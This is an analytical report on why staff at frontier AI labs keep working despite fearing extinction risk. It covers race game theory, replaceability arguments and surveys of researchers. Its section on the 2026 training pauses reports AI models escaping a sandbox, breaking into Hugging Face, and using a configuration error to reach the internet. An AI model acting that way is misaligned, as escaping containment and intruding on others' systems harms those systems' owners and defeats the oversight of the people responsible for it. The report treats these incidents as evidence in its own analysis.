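# Why Employees at AI Companies Keep Building Technology They Consider Dangerous

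## The question and the explanations on offer

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many of their researchers and engineers think the technology carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control over the future. In September 2026, two of them said so unusually plainly. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned of the danger in a public post. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI models pursue what people want them to pursue), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. In a follow-up, also reported in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he wrote that he thinks the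 risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build ever better successors, and he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning such a system.

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee AI models, followed with a thread in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one insider's impression, not a count. If it is right, ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because the more worried employees are the senior ones, who presumably know the models best and could most easily find work elsewhere.

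People in the field call a number like Hubinger's a p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has offered such numbers himself, told CNN that anybody who does so is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). But someone who honestly guesses 10%, or even 1%, still needs a reason to spend the day making the models stronger. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, observes that after signing their warnings most of these people "just go back to work, build more powerful AI".

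### Whose decision needs explaining

This report is about employees. Founders and executives are a separate case because they set a company's course and deal with governments. The reasons Sam Altman runs OpenAI may not explain why an employee there tunes its training runs.

Employees' reasons also depend on the kind of work they do. Safety work aims to make AI models controllable or to measure their dangers. Capabilities work makes them more powerful, for instance through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Marks does safety research and is at Anthropic because he hopes it will lower the chance of extinction. A pretraining researcher with the same fears needs a longer argument, and can make one because the two kinds of work partly overlap. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that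 executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have claimed more powerful models also tend to follow users' intentions better, and that both companies hope such models will work out how to make their successors safe. If so, some capabilities work is also safety work. But Nolan adds that when a stronger model does fail to follow those intentions, the consequences can be more severe.

Public discussion tends to merge three questions: why companies race, why a person joins one of them, and why that person stays. Marks's thread offers an answer to the first, which is that developers go on because of "commercial incentives" and because they believe they are racing others who would be less responsible. Commentators then apply the same answer to employees. Business Insider's list of reasons why researchers keep building, retold in Romanian in Digi24's *Motivele pentru care cercetătorii în domeniul AI continuă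 să construiască sisteme*, starts with money, but its argument is that Anthropic and OpenAI succeed by selling better AI and that employees are part of that race. This explains what a firm does, but not yet why an engineer with other offers works there.

People's reasons for staying at an AI company can also differ from their reasons for joining. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, writes that he joined Anthropic in October 2024 largely because he believed its founding premise, that the world would be better off if people who understood the risks developed the technology. He left in 2026, in part because he no longer felt confident that the company's existence did the world any good. Another person might lose the same belief but stay because of friends, an unfinished project or company shares.

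### Motives and justifications

A justification is a claim that would make a choice right if it were true, while a motive is whatever actually moves the person to make that choice. A person may do the world good while working for the money, or may act from love of humanity while relying on a terrible argument.

The distinction matters most with the reply that if American labs stop, China will get there first. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the If Anyone Builds It online companion to their book against building superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object that people did not give this reason when OpenAI began, and that anyone who sincerely feared both outcomes would at least bring up a treaty. They suspect, though they call it a guess, that the China argument feels right as a justification, whether or not it drew anyone into the field. The timing is a fair point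 against China as a reason for joining, but it has less force against China as a reason for staying, since people do find new reasons to stay in a job.

Asking employees directly has limited value because of motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion that suits their interests while believing themselves impartial. In the discussion under *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, a commenter who works at Anthropic and holds equity wrote that this "doesn't affect my decisionmaking that much". That may well be true, but someone whose judgement the equity had biased would write the same sentence just as sincerely. What employees do is better evidence, especially after they have sold their shares, a rival has stopped, or the argument for being there has failed.

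### The explanations and what each one predicts

In a collective-action trap, each party does best by going on, although all would be better off if all stopped. Marks describes such a trap among labs, where whoever slows down alone gives the lead to somebody less careful. The matching idea for an employee is replaceability, the claim that if one person refuses a job, someone else does it and the outcome hardly changes. An employee who accepts this does not feel pivotal, meaning that they do not think their own choice decides the outcome. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, an OpenAI researcher reasons that if they leave, OpenAI will probably destroy the world anyway, and that if OpenAI closed, Google would do it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this sort of explanation is overdone but contains some truth. Replaceability also removes only a reason to leave, so explaining why employees stay requires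 a further motive, such as pay, fame or enjoyment of the work.

If the trap keeps people building, they should favour a binding joint slowdown and welcome it when it comes. There is some early evidence that they favour one. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. But signing a letter takes little effort, and this one asked for tools for a slowdown, not a slowdown itself. If staff fought a verifiable limit that bound every lab, that would be strong evidence against the trap. The signers' return to work is not evidence against it, because people in a trap would also keep working.

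Status is rank in the esteem of peers, so people gain it only relative to others. In research, the pursuit of status is often a priority race, a competition to be first with a result, where the credit goes mainly to the first. If Anyone Builds It describes a researcher who looks forward to extra "power and fame by being on the winning team", and to important people's respectful looks in the meantime. Because status is relative, a slowdown that binds everybody leaves the order of the labs roughly as it was. So if status is the motive, researchers at the leading lab should mind a joint slowdown less than researchers at a lab that is catching up. People working just as hard on results that will never carry their names would be evidence against the status explanation, although their colleagues would still know who did what. Status can also be a reason to leave, since a well-timed public resignation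 can earn a good deal of esteem.

One explanation is that employees stay mainly for the money. Vesting is the schedule by which employees come to own promised company shares by staying, and a tender offer is an arranged sale in which employees of a private company can turn shares into cash. A stock market listing can also let employees sell shares, and Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing one at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. If money is the main reason employees stay, departures should cluster after vesting dates and share sales. People who leave shortly before a large payout, and forfeit it, are evidence against this explanation.

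High pay alone is weak evidence that AI labs are compensating employees for work that troubles their consciences. Economists use the term "compensating differential" for the pay people give up for a pleasant job or demand for an unpleasant or shameful one. Labs that had to overcome bad consciences would pay more than other employers do for the same skills, but so would labs that were bidding for scarce talent. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, the computer scientist Newport rejects money as the cause, at least for companies. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could drop their most alarming work, on agents that pursue long tasks by themselves, with almost no effect on projected revenue. He guesses that the companies are instead driven by a quasi-religious belief in technological salvation. Even if he is right about revenue, an employee's shares can rise on what investors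 hope for, so his argument doesn't rule out money as a motive for staff.

Job satisfaction comes from the work itself, through interest, mastery, good colleagues and a sense of meaning. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes an Anthropic employee who watches the models improve all day, "often mesmerized, even spooked", and then spends nights and weekends talking it over with people who are similarly obsessed. This is a composite portrait, not data, but it shows how danger can strengthen the motive, since work that might end the world feels important in a way that most software does not. Evidence that researchers accepted lower pay to keep access to the strongest models would support this explanation. Another test is under way because AI models now do much of the programming. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* reports that Coxon described in an interview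 how strange it was to do so little of it himself. If mastery is what keeps people, more of them should leave as they do less of the programming. An unchanged rate of departures would mean that mastery was not the reason they stayed, though the other rewards of the work still could be.

Many employees would give a simpler answer, that they are right to be there. They might have either of two reasons. One is that taking part lowers the risk, because a careful lab at the front is better than a careless one, or because nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe from a distance. The other is that the benefits, such as an end to poverty or disease, justify the risk. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* lists all of these. The first reason depends heavily on how suddenly AI might improve itself. The software engineer Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*,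 explains that many AI researchers expect that the first lab to achieve self-improvement will get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. On that view, a careful researcher ought to be working around the clock. If improvement is gradual, a lead matters much less. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told Mint that he expects bottlenecks that will take years to clear.

People who stay because they believe they lower the risk should be able to name what would make them leave, and should leave when it happens. They should also work hard to end the race. Soares, posting as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether building a deadly technology more safely than one's rivals is moral, but he is confident that whoever tries it has an even greater duty to change the circumstances. If people still conclude that they should stay after every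 argument for staying has failed, that counts against this explanation. According to Zarkesh, something like this happened at Anthropic as a company, which was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and came to regard pushing forward as desirable. New circumstances can justify a new strategy, so the drift is suggestive at most. People who stay because they believe the benefits justify the risk should accept delay only reluctantly, because AI might have saved some of the people who die during each year of it. An employee who longs for a long pause probably doesn't believe that the benefits justify the risk.

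Two further explanations deny that the belief is what it seems. The first is that it is marketing. Critics say that the labs are hyping their products to raise valuations and to attract regulation that would favour the incumbents, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports. David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to President Trump, speaks of a "regulatory capture agenda", according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, and the science writer Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. If they are right, people with shares to sell should voice the most alarm, and should voice less once they leave. Equal alarm among outsiders would be evidence against this explanation, and Alexander (2026) makes that his main reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, citing academics with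 no company ties, former employees who gave up equity, and a 2013 debate in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the danger before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This rules out the idea that the companies invented the fear, but a company could still be publicising a sincere fear because doing so is profitable.

The remaining possibility is that employees hold the belief without feeling it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many people in the labs say in public that AI could be catastrophic, and tell themselves so, without actually expecting a catastrophe to happen to them. Getting used to talk of catastrophe would make this easier. Yudkowsky and Soares note that bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, while AI researchers casually exchange double-digit estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Axios'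 *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* offers a milder reading, that 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. If the belief is not felt, people who say 10% should save for retirement and plan for children just as their unworried colleagues do. Sacrifices in their private lives that no one else sees would suggest that they mean it. Marks's remark about seniority fits poorly with the role of habit, since the people with the longest exposure should be the most numb. It does not refute the whole idea, because he could observe only how concerned his colleagues seemed.

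## Models of the race and of one employee's choice

The collective-action trap is easier to model mathematically than the other explanations, and economists and philosophers have modeled it many times. Their models describe companies, or sometimes states, and show when a lab will keep racing even though it would prefer everyone to stop. Employees hardly appear in these models, so one employee's choice needs a separate calculation, which gives a very different result.

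### Why competitors cut back on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model from which much of the later work starts. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a less capable team can beat a better one by taking fewer of them. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

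A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a competitor wins safely, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins safely, while a team with e = 1 considers a competitor's safe win as bad as a disaster. A lab that does not hate its competitors but distrusts what they would do with a working AI also has a high e.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting a competitor win, is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × se/μ. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at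 s = μ/(en), or at full safety if the formula gives 1 or more. The probability of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with the number of teams and with enmity. It falls as μ grows, because when μ is large, skill decides the race and cutting safety gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everybody knows everybody's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

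| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities raises the danger because teams can tell when the race is close. If all capabilities are public, the best team wins, and it can maintain a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e. With a narrow lead, it has to drop nearly all its precautions. Wide leads do not offset this, because safety cannot go above 1.

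There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when precautions strongly affect speed and enmity is low. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams gamble, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

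### What the newer models change

In the 2013 model, each team chooses once and cannot react to the others, whereas real labs watch each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm can race at top speed or pace itself, which means staying level with safety knowledge.

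A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its competitor's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, their profits therefore grow faster than under pacing by (1 − g)(α − β). When the rate of disaster is below that value, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so there is no trap in terms of profit. A firm that slows down while its competitor races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. When the rate of disaster is above this higher value, a firm earns more by slowing down even if its competitor never does. The firms are in something like a trap only when the rate is between the two values. Both would then earn more by pacing, and joint pacing is stable once it exists, but so is racing. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down until its competitor has caught up, and then has to race anyway, earns 0.3396 per unit of its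 initial profit. It would earn 0.3448 by racing from the start, and this difference of about 1.5% is enough to make it race.

Here, information about competitors makes restraint easier. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a model, a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds, and Fudenberg and Koh find that long delays can make joint pacing impossible. This is compatible with the 2013 result. Knowing that a competitor is close tempts a team to take more risk when it must choose once and for all, whereas firms that can respond to each other need to see each other's progress. The frontier labs seem closer to the second situation, so I would not take the 2013 result as an argument for secrecy.

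The number of competitors also matters in a newer paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). It models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. As the number of firms grows, they put a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article from her university, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda gives a reason that amounts to replaceability at the company level: a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope" to win.

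Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of these forces. In his baseline, three competing labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power goes into research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. Labs go too fast for two reasons: each counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and each wants the prize for arriving early. If Gan removes the prize first, over 90% of the difference in risk disappears. When he averages the results from removing the two causes in either order, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% when the starting risk is 25%.

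I would put little weight on those percentages. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then sets the pull of the prize at whatever strength makes that their best choice. His figure for that pull therefore includes the effect of anything his other terms leave out. If labs race partly for prestige, or because their staff love the work, he would still be counting those motives as commercial competition.

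### Two firms and a prize of 100

A small example helps show which belief drives the decision to race. Two firms share a prize of 100, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. The risk of disaster is 5% if both go slowly, 18% if one races and 20% if both race. Firms that behave alike split the prize equally, so two slow firms expect 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 each. The example leaves open how much of the prize a lone racer takes.

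| | Lone racer takes 80 | Lone racer takes 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 47.5 each | 47.5 each |
| One races: the racer gets | 65.6 | 45.1 |
| One races: the slow firm gets | 16.4 | 36.9 |
| Both race | 40 each | 40 each |

If a lone racer takes 80, each firm does better by racing, whatever the other firm does. Against a slow competitor, a firm gets 65.6 by racing and 47.5 by going slowly. Against a racing competitor, it gets 40 by racing and 16.4 by going slowly. Both firms therefore race and get 40, though each would get 47.5 if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down is worthless here because each firm does best by breaking it.

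If a lone racer gets only 55 of the 100, a firm does better to go slowly if its competitor does (47.5 against 45.1), but it still does better to race if its competitor races (40 against 36.9). This is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it can count on the other. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when a lone racer can expect more than about 58. Below about 51, going slowly is best even against a firm that races. The risks of disaster are the same in all these cases, so the trap comes from the belief that the winner takes nearly everything. Many AI researchers hold a strong form of that belief, which Goedecke sums up as "There are no draws in the AI race". If they are wrong, they may be racing when an agreement would have held.

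The example also counts extinction only as the loss of the prize. That may be reasonable for a company, which cannot lose more than everything it has, but the people who run it would also lose their lives and their children. Suppose the lone racer takes 80 and a disaster counts as a further loss of L. Racing against a slow competitor is then the better choice only until L reaches about 139, or 1.4 times the whole prize. Racing against another racer remains the better choice until L reaches 1,180, because one firm's restraint then lowers the risk only from 20% to 18%. People whose L lies between these two values are therefore in a stag hunt, where racing is the better choice only if the competitor races, even with a prize of 80 for the winner.

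*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who teaches philosophy, reaches the same conclusion with a simpler rule. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a p(doom) of 10% is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The author also points out that this threshold doesn't depend on how terrible losing would be. A firm or country whose competitor has really stopped cannot lose the race, so the fear of losing is a reason to demand proof that the competitor has stopped, but not to continue once that proof exists.

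The heads of two labs have talked as if they were in a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all competitors would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed, adding that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and models what happens when firms doubt each other's good sense. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to the end are both stable. But a chief executive in a true prisoner's dilemma might also say that he would pause if the others did, since he would lose nothing by saying it and they might believe him.

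Real competitors are seldom equal, which makes restraint harder. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. As in the example above, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. But for some values, the leading state prefers to pause while the trailing state prefers to race because it has a small chance of overtaking. An exploratory result with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is consistent with this.

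### One employee who leaves

Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million if she left. Suppose also that she values her own life at $10 million, meaning she would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. The added safety she gets from leaving is then worth $10 to her, which almost any salary outweighs, as does the bother of looking for another job. If she is selfish, it is rational for her to stay, however frightened she is.

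Counting everyone else's lives changes the result. Leaving will almost certainly save nobody, but it has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all of the roughly 8 billion people alive. The expected number of lives saved, averaged over all the ways things might go, is therefore about 8,000. An altruist who accepts these numbers has to leave.

Even a slightly altruistic employee would have reason to quit. Suppose leaving costs her $1 million in pay. Spread over 8,000 lives, that is $125 a life. If she would give $125 to save a stranger, she should quit, even if she values her own life at $10 million. Very few people care less about strangers than that, so selfishness alone doesn't explain why worried employees stay, unless they have never done the calculation or don't believe its first assumption.

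The first line is open to doubt because nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction, so the figure is only an assumption. If 10,000 people are equally responsible for a 10% risk, each person's share is one in 100,000, or 80,000 expected lives. (Risk does not divide this evenly in practice, since the last few people on a project may matter much more or much less than the average.) If the company replaces 90% of her work after she leaves, her departure reduces the risk by the assumed one in a million. If it replaces 99%, leaving saves 800 expected lives, and at 99.9% it saves 80.

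How replaceable a conscientious employee must be to justify staying depends on how much good she does with the job. Suppose she gives away $5 million over her career and that $5,000 saves a life, a common rough figure for the best charities. Her gifts then save 1,000 people. If her share of the harm is 80,000 deaths, staying does more good than harm only if the company would replace more than about 98.75% of what she contributes. An altruist can therefore use the trap to justify staying only if she is almost entirely replaceable, whereas a selfish person doesn't need that justification.

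All of this assumes that her work adds to the danger. If she does safety work and a less careful person would replace her, her departure might raise the risk by one in a million, in which case the same arithmetic implies that staying would save 8,000 lives in expectation. The numbers are so large that whether she should stay depends almost entirely on whether her work raises or lowers the risk, and that is also the question on which she can most easily deceive herself.

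### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

"It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, examines such excuses. People who say this may mean that their own contribution is too small to matter, or that somebody else would do the same thing. Glover's best-known example concerns the first meaning. A hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. Next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so no bandit makes a difference that any villager could notice, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that a fraction of a noticeable harm counts as a fraction of that harm and not as zero. By the same reasoning, an employee who adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is responsible for 8,000 expected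 deaths in a population of 8 billion, even if the added chance seems too small to think about.

But the example of the beans does not rebut the excuse that somebody else would do it. If another bandit would take whatever this one leaves, the villagers gain nothing from his restraint. Whether the excuse holds depends on the facts about the replacement, and laboratory experiments suggest that people use it readily.

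The excuse that someone else would do the job seems weaker for some employees of frontier labs than for others. The labs outbid each other for particular researchers, which they would have no reason to do if they could immediately hire someone equally good. This suggests that the labs consider their best researchers far from replaceable. An ordinary engineer has a better claim to the excuse, and the claim improves as AI models take over more of the programming, since the replacement may be partly a model that is already running. A human replacement hired from a bank adds to the total effort, but one hired from another frontier lab leaves a gap there. The excuse also works only for one person at a time, since the more than 1,300 employees who signed the July letter could not all have been replaced if they had left together.

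Bernard Williams, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, considers a case in which the replacement would be worse. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. His wife has to work, which strains the whole family. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job at a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. When George objects to such weapons, the colleague replies that the laboratory will exist whether or not he joins, and that if he declines, the job will go to a man without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research more zealously.

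Someone who counts only consequences would tell George to take the job, because his family would gain and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought this answer was not obvious and probably wrong. He objected that someone who reasons this way treats George's deepest commitments as one more item to add up, and holds him as responsible for what another man would do as for what he does himself. On this view, even if George is perfectly replaceable, that does not settle whether he should take the job, because it also matters what he spends his life doing.

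Even if one agrees with the older colleague that George should take the job, George is a poor model for most people at a frontier lab. His taking the job reduces harm only because he would do the work less well, or at least more slowly, than the keen man who would otherwise get it. A pretraining researcher may also say that somebody more reckless would otherwise have her job, but if she works nights and weekends to get the next model out, she isn't slowing the work as George would. She can still argue that her lab should be first because it is the more careful one, but that argument assumes she makes a difference, so she can't also claim that she makes none. George's excuse fits somebody who uses the position to slow dangerous work or make it safer, as long as she keeps her scruples while doing the job.

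### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed down alone twice in two months, which no lab would do in a strict prisoner's dilemma. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18, 2026 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*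 (2026).

The pauses are fair evidence against the idea that competition leaves a lab no choice. An employee who thinks the market sets her company's speed has now seen the company pause without a treaty. But the pauses are weak evidence that a lab would stop over extinction risk. Both were short and partial. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Axios reported that the August pause lasted two weeks and concerned reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at deployment. Both pauses also followed incidents. A company whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and investigations, and it bears those consequences alone. The trap concerns a danger that each lab shares with everybody else and therefore discounts. A lab that pauses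 to fix its own problems may be just as trapped as before when it comes to the shared danger.

A reading more favourable to OpenAI is that it stopped briefly because it feared a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, once the rate of disaster is high enough, a leading firm gains by slowing down briefly and then racing again, even if its competitor never slows. That pattern looks much like what happened. But I find the cost of the incidents a simpler explanation, because the stop came so soon after them.

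OpenAI also did not make it easy for others to join in. It resumed training on October 1 but did not announce this until October 23, so a competitor that relied on public statements to match the September pause could have stayed paused three weeks too long. A pause of several months by a lab with no breach to repair, while its competitors carried on, would be much better evidence against the trap. Amodei's September proposal does not go that far. Umoh (2026) points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits he wants on the pace of development depend on the whole industry coordinating, not on Anthropic acting alone.

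## Surveys of AI researchers and lab staff

How many employees would welcome a slowdown that applied to every lab depends partly on how many think the danger is real. Thousands of AI researchers have answered surveys on that question. Most of them work at universities, so their answers are better evidence of views in the wider profession than of views inside the frontier labs.

### The AI Impacts series

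The longest-running source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts carried out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organisers write individually to people who have published at leading AI conferences, and pay them to answer. Their main question about the dangers of AI is how likely future AI progress is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A second version covers only catastrophes that happen because people cannot control advanced AI, and a third covers only the next 100 years. Each respondent gets one version at random.

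*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 survey round, which 2,778 researchers answered, about 15% of those contacted. Of these, 1,321 answered the general version of the question about existential risk from AI. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard. A minority who gave very high estimates raised the mean. In the 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

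The fourth round came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before the break-ins and training pauses of 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports the figures. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. They kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

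The doubling of the median exaggerates the change, since the mean rose by about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few more respondents choose the higher figure.

Non-response is a bigger problem, since nine in ten of the researchers invited did not answer, and those who were worried may have been more likely to respond. At the Harvard event, whose attendees had chosen to come, the median estimate was between 40% and 60%. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as the others, the 51% in the sample would correspond to about 34% of everyone invited. If they were three times as likely, it would still be about 26%.

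These results show that worry about extinction extends well beyond the labs, which counts against the idea that talk of it is marketing. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that in 2023 the median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was at least 5% among both academics and people in industry. The median was already 5% in 2016, before Anthropic existed.

The 2024 round also included a question about which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Even if everyone who preferred a slower pace also put the risk at 10% or more, at least about 17% of respondents, a third of the worried group, must have put it that high without wanting to slow down. Fear of losing a race, as in the collective-action trap, cannot easily explain their answer,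 because the question was about the pace of the whole world. They may think that the benefits justify the risk or that a slower pace would not make AI any safer, or they may not take their own estimates very seriously.

A newer, much smaller poll had similar results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and that almost 40% wanted to slow down the most advanced AI. With so few respondents, chance alone could move that figure by nearly ten percentage points, so it does not prove that opinion has shifted since 2024.

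It is uncertain how far these findings apply to frontier labs. The organisers think their sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences the sample comes from.

### The dispute over the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argues that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that most respondents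 analyzed the risks carefully, and would rather see money go to research that assesses each risk and benefit.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In the FAQ, which answers critics in general, she adds that people have often claimed that nobody working in AI is worried. Even rough guesses refute that claim, although she warns against treating them as reliable forecasts.

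Dietterich's point about assumed machines does not affect the extinction figures above, because none of the three versions contains that assumption. His point about guesswork is harder to answer, and Grace's best evidence against a biased sample partly supports it. In 2023, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as the whole group. This means the result was not produced by worried activists answering the survey in large numbers, but also that many people gave a number for something they had hardly considered. They may have meant little more by 5% than "probably not, but who knows". Someone who gives that number only to fill in a questionnaire does not need a special reason to keep going to work. But respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so more thought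 does not seem to make the worry disappear.

The form of the answer may also affect the estimates. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which some people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer as "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, only one study has found this effect, and that someone who means one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a reasonable defence of the median, but her own respondents gave very different dates for what sound like nearly the same event. In the 2024 round, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not give even odds that every occupation would be automated until 2098.

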